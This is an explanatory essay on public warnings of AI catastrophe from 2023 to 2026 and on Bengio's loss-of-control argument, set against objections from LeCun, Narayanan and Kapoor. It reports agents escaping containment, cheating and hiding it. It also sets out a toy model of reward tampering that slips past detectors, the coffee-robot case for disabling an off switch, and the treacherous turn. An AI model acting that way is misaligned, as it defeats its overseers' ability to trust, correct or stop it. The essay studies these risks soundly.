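# Warnings of AI catastrophe from leading researchers and the case for international coordination

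## Who has warned of AI catastrophe and what they said

Since 2023, some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned publicly that the technology they helped to build could cause a catastrophe. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, shared computing's most prestigious prize for work on the methods behind today's systems. The warnings have included open letters, a one-sentence statement, a paper in the journal *Science* and, in September 2026, a speech to the United Nations Security Council. Nearly all of them include a request. The signatories of a March 2023 open letter appealed first to companies, but by 2026 most of the requests were for governments to act jointly.

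### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same model writes software, drafts contracts and answers questions about chemistry, so nobody can list in advance everything it might be good at. Companies now run these models as agents as well as chatbots. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps and takes actions, such as running code or using websites, without a person directing each one. A person still has to decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may act on a mistake before anyone checks it.

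Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise because developers do not write out a modern system's behaviour as a list of rules. They train the system, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, and a high score can come apart from whatever the developers hoped to measure. Loss of control is a further step: a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A misaligned program that its owner can switch off is a defective product, which is bad but familiar. (A perfectly obedient program can also do enormous damage, if the person giving the orders wants damage.)

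Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of society. Existential risk is the extreme case, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential if society recovered. A world in which everyone survives but machines permanently make all the decisions would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could no longer shape its future. Press coverage often conflates the two risks, but many people who find extinction far-fetched readily believe a catastrophe could happen.

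### The people

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal, and CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* describes him as the most cited scientist alive. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he told fellow researchers that he had known the arguments about AI safety for some time, from books and conversations, but had not taken them seriously. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, he realised that the field was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He began to think about his children and his grandchild, who "might not have a life in 10, 20 years". He had strongly promoted AI and assumed that scientific advances were always good, and he admitted that giving this up was hard.

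In that account, Bengio describes his surprise at the speed of AI progress and gives a personal motive. He said in the same talk that nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and he does not claim in his account that it is likely. His case rests on how severe the outcome would be and on the fact that its probability is unknown.

Since then he has founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is trustworthy by design. The governments of Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science for policymakers, loosely modelled on the reports of the UN's climate panel. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the February 2026 edition (Bengio, 2026). Neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any policy, so his requests to governments are his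 own. His warnings also cover harms short of extinction. In AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and added that the shutdown of a banking system would still be very serious.

Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. Well before ChatGPT, he argued that the more competent a machine is, the more dangerous it will be if it single-mindedly pursues a badly specified objective.

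Paul Christiano is a generation younger. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped make chatbots usable. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has signed none of the major warnings. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) presents him as a sceptic who attributes recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures.

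### From the pause letter to the call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the first of the big open letters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. They wrote that systems able to compete with human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and that the labs had entered an "out-of-control race". In this debate, a race is competition in which each company or country fears that slowing down for safety will let a rival get ahead. The harms they listed ranged from propaganda and job losses to the loss of control over civilisation.

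Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories of the open letter calling for a pause, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. Russell signed, and so did Bengio, as Mila, the research institute he founded, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Hinton did not sign, nor did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and the labs did not pause. In Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they were not asking for a halt to AI research in general or for the withdrawal of products already on the market, a narrower request than much of the commentary suggested.

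Two months later, the heads of those labs did sign a warning, the 22-word Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories hold that reducing the danger that AI wipes out humanity should be "a global priority", and they put that danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement, lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell together with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

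The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, in a preamble, they said people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. It did, but the statement gives no probability or date for extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen, and proposes no policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, added in the press release that reducing the risk "will require global action", but nobody else signed that claim.

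"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, had 25 authors, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They argued that companies were shifting towards systems that act autonomously, and that such systems might outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. The dangers they described included large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. They wrote that society had to take this possibility seriously, though they did not forecast it, and that preparations fell far short of what was needed.

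They asked companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They asked governments to set up fast-acting expert institutions, to require risk assessments, and to be ready to license the most capable future models, or to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. The University of Oxford released the paper the day before an AI summit in Seoul, along with a comment from Russell that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do (University of Oxford, 2024).

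The next two appeals gave more weight to international institutions and agreements. In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that each country create an authority to respond to AI incidents within its borders, and that these authorities cooperate. Fortune (2024) reported that in the long term they wanted a new international body to make sure that states adopt minimum safety measures, including a register of models and "tripwires", which are danger signs, agreed in advance, that would trigger action. A year later some 200 people, including former presidents and ministers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A red line is an AI capability, behaviour or use that parties agree never to allow. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gives examples such as AI that develops chemical weapons or copies itself without human involvement, and describes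 a path from draft red lines to a binding treaty.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), released in October, makes the strongest request in the series. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Superintelligence usually means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and several leading companies have said they want to build it. An accompanying paragraph lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and "potential human extinction".

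The Future of Life Institute, which also organised this appeal, reported in a newsletter that almost 65,000 people had signed it. They included eight Nobel laureates, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao, and public figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The company chiefs who had signed the extinction sentence did not sign this appeal. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the letters and finds that the heads of the leading labs endorsed a text about extinction that restricted nothing, but did not sign texts that would restrict their own work. The reason could be self-interest or honest disagreement about the remedy, and the signatures alone are not enough to tell which.

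The proposed prohibition can be read as more or less strict. After signing, Russell said in a comment that The Daily Beast reproduced that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but merely a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A supporter who expects the two conditions to be met in five years wants something rather different from one who expects they never will be, though both signed the same statement.

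### The statements of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a warning titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 names in one count and more than 1,300 later. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer.

The signatories are concerned about the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over improving AI systems, progress may speed up, and the signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society may need to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. So they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development across all developers.

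The signatories want the ability to slow down later, but they do not ask anyone to do so now. A person could sign while hoping that nobody ever uses that ability. Some signatories, commenting in a personal capacity, went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival depends on coordinating to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, was more measured. He valued the statement for making it common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

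Events that same summer changed the tone of the warnings. OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and other companies reported incidents of their own. In September more than 100 experts signed a public letter supporting independent oversight of the most advanced AI companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). In October a group of scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which had 420 signatories, including Bengio and Hinton.

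Reporters presented the October letter as a demand for a global regulator, but its text is more modest. The signatories make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, and should begin by disconnecting such models from the internet.
- Governments and experts should help to establish an international body that standardises best practice for alignment and for containment, and that records containment failures.
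- Organisations must report security incidents of this kind to the body, which should eventually make them public.

The letter does not mention extinction or powers to inspect, fine or forbid. It also does not choose between two explanations of the summer's incidents, that the models were misaligned or that the companies had neglected ordinary security practice, and it calls for work on both. A security researcher who thinks talk of AI takeover is nonsense could agree with all of it. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed, told Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that the letter grew out of conversations across the AI and security communities, which would explain the careful wording.

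### Bengio at the Security Council

Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* is the most complete short statement of the position of those who warn of AI catastrophe, because it combines a claim about present systems with lists of threats and requests.

He told the Council that in recent months, AI agents from leading companies had acted dangerously and against instructions, in ways "that would be crimes if committed by a human". They had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks, altered their answers to hide the cheating and tried to avoid detection. In response to the suspicion that companies exaggerate such stories for publicity, he said that many independent experts had validated the behaviour. He called the dangers "real and imminent", but acknowledged that the future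 is uncertain and that people debate it.

Outsiders can check only this opening part of the speech, and it does not prove enough to support the rest. The agents cheated and broke into computers, which is evidence that developers cannot yet fully direct them. It does not establish how much worse the behaviour would become in a more capable system, and Bengio gave no probability for that.

He then named three threats.

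**Catastrophic misuse.** People deliberately use AI to cause harm. Bengio's example was terrorists.

**Concentration of power.** The few who control advanced AI could gather economic, political or military power. Bengio named this threat to the Council without elaborating, but in his 2025 talk he had described a couple of countries and a few companies using superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else, even after working out how to make it safe.

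**Loss of control.** Nobody, the owners included, can reliably direct or stop the system.

The three threats differ in the source of the harm, which can be a malicious user, a legitimate owner, or the AI system itself. The classification is useful because a remedy for one threat can make another worse. In the same talk, Bengio discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Releasing a model this way spreads power more widely but makes it impossible to stop a malicious user from removing the safety training. Restricting the most capable systems to two or three companies has the opposite effects. He called navigating between these risks "really difficult".

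Bengio told the Council that companies are choosing to race. He said they admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solution, and then say that competition forces them to continue. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." This is in tension with the employees' July statement, whose signatories describe the pressure as something no company can resist alone. But Bengio said of companies changing course, "We shouldn't count on it," and his conclusion that governments have to step in together is close to the signatories'.

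His requests start from the principle that no person, company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy. They would also have to monitor and report all security incidents. He asks governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance.

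He ended with three broader aims. He said science must be truly independent of the companies, with a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. He also said a global dialogue on developing the technology for the public good should replace decisions by a small group. Finally, he said countries should work together on AI that is safe by design, with international agreements to guarantee it.

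Although Bengio did not ask for a pause of fixed length or for a ban on superintelligence by name, a rule that nobody may train a system without first showing it to be safe could stop a great deal of development, since by his account developers cannot show this today. The rule would also cover many useful systems, because they could cause large-scale harm in the wrong hands. Its effect would therefore depend almost entirely on what the independent experts accept as a demonstration of safety.

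### Toronto, November 2026

Christiano was the 2026 speaker in the annual series of public lectures that Hinton hosts in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened with the point he considered most important, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the coming three years.

Christiano used "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition or soon after. He said it would end human sovereignty even if nobody died, so a takeover in his sense is an existential catastrophe with or without deaths. Wells ran the report under the line that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim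 than the remarks quoted in the report.

Christiano also gave a time frame: he put the risk at close to 50% if development continues as fast as possible, with most of it more than a year away and some within the next six to 12 months. No collective statement goes nearly this far. Christiano has unusually good access, but this is one researcher's judgment, and he presented it as such.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton told the audience he and his peers had assumed throughout his career that neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now believes that superintelligence is closer than he had thought and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He compared humans supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said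 there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. He thinks training on human ratings does not solve this, because a system may produce answers people like while still pursuing goals that nobody intended.

A week after the lectures, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) explains the reasoning. If the leading labs later slow down for safety, a rival that can steal their methods could carry on from where they stopped, and the slowdown would achieve nothing. Christiano thought that fixing security would take months, perhaps a year. He conceded that few people share this view, and stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and not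 for OpenAI's board.

### Claims of different strength

The warnings contain at least four distinct claims: that the risk deserves priority, that catastrophe is probable, that it is near, and that AI development should stop. Everyone who issued them accepts some version of the first claim, but they differ on the other three.

| Text | How probable? | How near? | Should development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
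| Future of Life Institute, pause letter (March 2023) | No estimate; AI "can pose" profound risks | Labs are already racing | Yes, for six months, above the level of GPT-4 |
| Center for AI Safety, Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | No claim | No claim | No request |
| "Managing extreme AI risks" (May 2024) | A possibility to take seriously | Perhaps this decade or the next | Only if worrying abilities appear |
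| *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) | No estimate | Companies aim for the coming decade | Yes, for superintelligence, until two conditions hold |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | "A real risk" | Automated AI research could be close | No, but build the means to slow down |
| Bengio, Security Council speech (September 2026) | No estimate; "extraordinary" severity | "Imminent" | For any system without a demonstration of safety |
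| *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) | Further incidents will occur without changes | Already happening | No; contain models and report failures |
| Christiano's lecture and interview (November 2026) | High | Within three years, possibly within one | Yes, for work on training algorithms, until security improves |

These claims are logically independent. A signatory of the 2023 statement may well think extinction is improbable, since a 1% chance would be reason enough to make the problem a global priority. Someone can want to prohibit superintelligence because nobody has shown it to be safe, without expecting disaster. Someone can also think disaster is likely and near but oppose a halt, for instance because they expect a less careful developer to take the lead.

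Hinton signed the statement on extinction and the call to prohibit superintelligence, but not the earlier pause letter. Amodei signed the statement on extinction and the employees' request for a means of pacing, but not the call for prohibition. Bengio has signed nearly every statement open to him. Most of the thousands of signatories endorsed something weaker than a thesis about AI and human extinction, or something about a different question. People nevertheless often add the lists together, as if thousands of experts had endorsed that one thesis.

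## Loss of control: the argument step by step

Loss of control needs more of an argument than the other two threats that Bengio named to the Security Council. Terrorists and dictators are familiar, but it is much less obvious why a program that a company owns and can switch off should become impossible to stop. Bengio has been working on an answer since 2023.

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), a post on his website, Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He started from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would surpass people, because it can copy itself onto other computers, pool what the copies learn, and read nearly the whole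 internet. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals of its own. That system would be potentially rogue unless its goals reliably included human well-being.

The argument so far is about what could happen. Bengio considered the objection that a rogue AI could be possible and still never exist. He agreed, and replied only that people might build one in several ways, deliberately or unknowingly. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay he published later that year, he counted an AI with harmful goals as rogue whether or not any human intended the outcome. The argument that a rogue AI is possible is hard to fault, unless one thinks brains do something no computer can. But governments can't prepare for every terrible thing that is possible.

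The accidental route therefore carries most of the weight, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, tried to show how ordinary training could lead to it. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, their word for the range of actions open to a system. (Someone with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and have plenty of aims, but has no affordances.) Turned into premises, with one more about the future, their argument runs like this:

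1. Developers may produce an AI agent with a goal that they did not intend and would not accept.
2. The agent is capable enough to pursue that goal against human opposition.
3. Its environment allows it to, by giving it the network access, money, machines or human helpers that it needs.
4. Capabilities will keep growing, so a system too weak to satisfy the second premise may have a successor that satisfies it.

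The paper includes the fourth premise because its argument doesn't depend on current AI being able to overpower humanity. Bengio and colleagues accept that current AI may be unable to do this, and say only that counting on this to last seems dangerous.

A sceptic needs to refute only one of the argument's four uncertain premises, so the argument is weaker than it sounds. If each premise independently had a 50% chance of being true, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were true. The premises aren't independent, though, since people give more access to more capable systems. Even a low probability would be enough to concern Bengio, who told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that even a 1% chance of things going really badly was unacceptable to him.

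### How training could produce an unwanted goal

A "goal" here is an outcome that a system steers towards even when circumstances change. A system does not need feelings to have one. A thermostat has a goal in a very minimal sense, while an agent that tries a second route when the first is blocked has one in a richer sense.

Developers train a modern language model in two main stages, and Bengio and colleagues see a source of unwanted goals in each. In the first stage, the model learns to continue text that people wrote. People's goals show in what they write, and the model has to reproduce that pattern to predict the next word. It learns to imitate every kind of person in the training data, and the prompt determines which kind appears. Some of those people would lie to avoid being replaced if they were in an AI's position. Developers try to keep the model in a benevolent character, but they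 can't anticipate every context in which people will use it.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the system tries things, a person or a program scores the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can go wrong in two ways, which have different remedies.

Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing, a problem called goal misspecification. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with an admittedly apocryphal story about a nail factory. Planners set its managers a quota for the number of nails, and the factory turns out masses of tiny, useless ones. When the planners switch the quota to weight, it makes a few enormous nails, which are equally useless. Any measure that stands in for what people want will track it only up to a point, and a strong enough optimiser will find ways to score well without delivering what people want. Bengio and colleagues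 conclude that greater ability makes the problem worse, since a better optimiser can stray further from what people want while still scoring well.

Developers can also reward exactly the right thing and still produce a system that learns the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a well-known experiment, an agent playing a video game was rewarded only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned identical scores throughout training, so the scores could not distinguish between the two goals.

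The best objection to this part of the argument is that such failures look like ordinary bugs. The game character is not trying to deceive anyone, and developers can find its mistake by moving the coin. This holds for mistakes that show up in testing, but unwanted behaviour that scores well in the tests is harder to catch.

### Why cheating can pay

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not want. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a corporation whose lawyers find a legal way to avoid taxes. They call it "reward tampering" when a system goes further and takes control of the scoring mechanism itself, and they compare this to a corporation influencing how laws are written.

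Suppose developers train a coding agent and give it one point whenever its program passes a test. Honest work passes 40% of the time. The agent can also tamper with the test, which produces a pass 95% of the time if the developers don't catch it and scores nothing if they do. If they catch a fraction *d* of the attempts, tampering earns an average of 0.95 × (1 − *d*) points, against 0.40 for honest work. The two are equal when *d* = 1 − 0.40/0.95, or about 0.58. If the developers catch less than about 58% of attempts, tampering earns more, and training pushes the agent towards it even though nobody programmed it to cheat.

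The threshold depends on how hard the task is. If honest work passes 80% of the time, catching 16% of attempts to cheat is enough. If it passes 5% of the time, the developers must catch about 95%. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on tasks the system can't yet do, which are often the ones its developers most want to train it on. A penalty of a full point for each attempt the developers catch lowers the threshold in the first example from 58% to about 28%.

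The average detection rate can be misleading, however. Suppose there are two ways to tamper, a crude one that the developers catch 90% of the time and a subtle one that they catch 20% of the time. If nine attempts in ten are crude, the developers catch 83% of all tampering, well above the threshold, and might reasonably feel safe. But crude tampering earns about 0.10 points on average, while subtle tampering earns 0.76, nearly twice as much as honest work. Training will therefore suppress crude tampering and reinforce subtle tampering, and the overall detection rate will fall toward 20%. A drop in reports could then mean either that the agent is tampering less or that it is tampering in ways the developers usually miss.

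This toy model leaves out things that favour the developers. Training can't reinforce a trick the agent never tries, and developers may improve their detector in the meantime. They can also keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check the result. But the toy model shows why Bengio and colleagues worry about training against detected deception. They argue that if the underlying tendency stays in place, such training may select for systems that are good at hiding it. Bengio described the current practice to Wiblin as a game of cat and mouse, which gets harder because models can often tell when somebody is testing them.

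A takeover is far more extreme than a doctored test, and the 2025 paper connects the two with a thought experiment about a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by giving it fish, but the adult bear works out that it can take the fish. An AI agent's score is stored as a number in computer memory. An agent that understood this and could reach that memory might set the number to its maximum and keep it there. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from interfering. Bengio and colleagues cite a mathematical result that, under what they call mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward tampers with the reward mechanism.

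That result is about the best possible policy for an agent that pursues reward. Whether training produces such an agent is another matter, and the paper's own coin experiment suggests that it may not. The game agent didn't learn to pursue reward, or even the coin. It learned to run to the end of the level. A system that reinforcement learning has shaped may end up with habits, or with some odd goal that has nothing to do with the number in memory. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this by distinguishing a simple agent, which associates certain actions with reward, from a cleverer one that understands where the reward comes from. The move from the first to the second is plausible but is not part of the theorem. (An odd goal may be no safer, which is the next step in the argument.)

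### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

LeCun's best-known objection is to the first premise. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. He thinks people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to be in charge. He has pointed to orangutans, which are clever but not social and show no such desire, and to politicians' staff, who are often smarter than their bosses but still do what the boss wants.

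Stuart Russell answered him in a public exchange the same year with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose it earns one point for a delivery, and there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It can expect at most 0.98 points if it leaves the switch alone, and up to 1 if it disables it. A planner that maximises the reward will disable the switch because the expected reward is higher, even if it has no instincts, fear of death or interest in ruling people.

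Philosophers and AI researchers call self-preservation an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. Staying in operation helps with almost any task. More money, computing power and knowledge of its surroundings, including the people in them, would help too. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect self-preservation to emerge from many different starting goals. They add that a system weaker than its overseers would do best to hide such a goal until it could act on it safely.

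LeCun replied to Russell that one would have to be very stupid to build a powerful machine with such a bare objective. Designers would include terms for safety and add more when they saw unforeseen behaviour, much as societies add laws. He has since developed this idea into a design. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he proposes "objective-driven" systems with built-in guardrails to make them safe by construction. He compares the risk to that of airliners, which is low because of careful engineering and regulation.

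This answer would defeat the first premise if designers could fix an objective that included everything people care about and be sure that the system pursued only that objective. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody knows how to do either. Nobody can write a function that perfectly separates right from wrong, so the safety terms will have loopholes, and a system that gains by exploiting them will tend to find them. LeCun's comparison with law has the same problem, since companies with good lawyers regularly get around laws. Adding new terms later also works only if the system lets people do it.

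LeCun's position has not softened. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about the recent incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to confine a program. But Bengio's argument doesn't require an agent that rebels. An agent that does exactly what its instructions and rewards favour, and causes damage nobody wanted, is a case of goal misspecification, so LeCun's diagnosis and Bengio's can both be correct. LeCun's remedy, a better sandbox, weakens the third premise but not the first.

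The systems LeCun defends also differ from the ones companies sell. In French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a summary of a podcast interview, he holds that large language models are intrinsically unsafe and a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to develop a different kind of system that he designed. He and Bengio therefore agree that the current approach is wrong, and both want to replace it with something safe by construction. If companies don't replace it, LeCun expects progress to stall, while Bengio expects the approach to keep producing more capable agents.

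### The charge of anthropomorphism

Critics often say that the whole argument depends on treating a machine as a person. Words like "want", "deceive" and "self-preservation" belong to human psychology, and applying them to software may bring in human motives too. Bengio's illustrations don't help his case here. Besides using the example of a bear, he said on a World Economic Forum podcast that training an AI is like raising a baby tiger without knowing whether it will grow up friendly.

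Most of Bengio's argument doesn't depend on this vocabulary. The coffee robot and the 58% threshold are both calculations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) offers a test for intention that makes no reference to an inner life. The test is whether behaviour reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. An agent that gets out of its sandbox once may have done so by chance, but if it finds a different route each time somebody closes the last one, it makes sense to say that it is trying to get out, whether or not it has an inner life.

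A model that developers train to imitate human writing will resemble people in some of its behaviour. LeCun is right that AI never evolved, but it learns from the writing of people who did, and they wrote a great deal about not wanting to die.

The charge does apply to one habit in this literature. Bengio and colleagues recommend putting oneself "in the shoes of the AI" and working out the best course of action given some plausible set of goals. This method predicts what a coherent, far-sighted planner would do, but real systems may be neither coherent nor far-sighted. An agent whose tendencies shift with the wording of its prompt might cheat on a test and report the cheating minutes later. Such a system is unreliable and possibly dangerous, but it is unlikely to pursue a long-term plot against humanity. Experiments are needed to establish how coherent the goals of trained systems are and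 whether they become more coherent with scale.

### Whether capabilities will grow far enough

The second and fourth premises are about ability. In the 2023 post, Bengio gave reasons to think that AI could exceed human intelligence. He noted that a brain uses about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses about a million. Evolution had to limit the brain's energy use, but engineers can supply far more power. He also granted that brains have tricks AI researchers had not yet reproduced.

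Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why a system that learns by imitating people could outperform the people it imitates. It imitates nearly all sources of text at once, so it can combine knowledge that no single person has. It can search through far more possibilities than a human planner, as game-playing programs already do. Thousands of copies can work in parallel and exchange what they find faster than any human team could. And if systems become good enough at AI research, they can help build their successors.

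In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun told James Manyika of Google that there was "no question" machines would eventually match human intelligence in every domain. He disputes how and how soon this will happen. He argues that language models lack a proper model of the physical world and don't plan by searching for the best course of action, so scaling up current systems won't be enough and the field needs conceptual breakthroughs. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction (Park, 2026, in the Korean outlet iNews24). He said that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule. He added that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated.

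That exception is large because AI research consists of mathematics and software, and an agent would also need skill with software to get out of a sandbox, copy itself or break into a bank. A system could be very bad at physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher and still satisfy the second premise. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there may never be a single moment at which human-level AI arrives, because systems become superhuman at some things while remaining poor at others. They expected the risk to rise steadily as particular skills improved.

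Gradual progress is still good news if it gives people time to notice and fix problems. LeCun's comparison with aviation assumes this, since engineers learned from crashes and no crash could stop them from investigating. Bengio worries that AI may not give warnings of that kind. A system that behaves well under observation gives engineers no failure to investigate, and automated research could shorten the time between a model that causes minor trouble and one that causes a disaster. Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that superhuman capabilities might be a few years or decades away. His argument applies in either case, though LeCun's remedy of fixing problems as they appear is much more likely to work if those capabilities take decades.

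### Capability is not power

The most developed objection to the third premise comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that it will change society over decades, at the pace organisations learn to use it. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they would count electricity as normal too.

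They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do in a test, from power, which is the ability to change the world and depends on access, money, legal authority and other people's cooperation. A brilliant system with no permissions has very little power. They argue that discussions of superintelligence tend to move from capability to power as if enough intelligence automatically brought control of factories and armies. They also object to comparing AI with an unaided human, because the relevant opponent is a human organisation with its own AI tools, alarms and locks.

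In their account a dangerous system would also have to get past a series of employers. Before anyone let an AI run something important, it would have to prove itself on less important work, and a system that took its instructions with catastrophic literalness would fail early. They don't expect perfect alignment. They want developers and customers to surround AI with the kinds of control that engineers use elsewhere: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers, and the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. (They also favour resilience as a policy, which belongs with the question of when to act.)

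This seems to be the strongest objection, partly because it holds even if Bengio is right about goals. It also fits his own framework, in which reducing a system's affordances is one way to make it safer. He and his colleagues reply that people are handing over the access themselves. Giving a system only internet access confines it less than it may seem, because the head of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely. An agent could hire, persuade or pay people. Companies want agents that work for longer with less supervision because they are more useful, and a firm that insists on approving every action will lose customers to one that doesn't.

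A good track record offers less protection than it appears to if a system can tell a trial from real use. Bengio and colleagues describe how an agent might act aligned until it has what it needs to do otherwise, which the literature calls a treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that can be solved with better tests and with controls that don't depend on trusting the system. Whether they are right depends on how good those controls are and whether people keep using them when they slow work down.

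Bengio makes a similar point about the proper opponent. Well-behaved AI systems might protect people from rogue ones, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that defence keeps pace with attack in every field. In their example, a rogue system secretly prepares a contagious virus. Friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months or years, and many people could die in the meantime.

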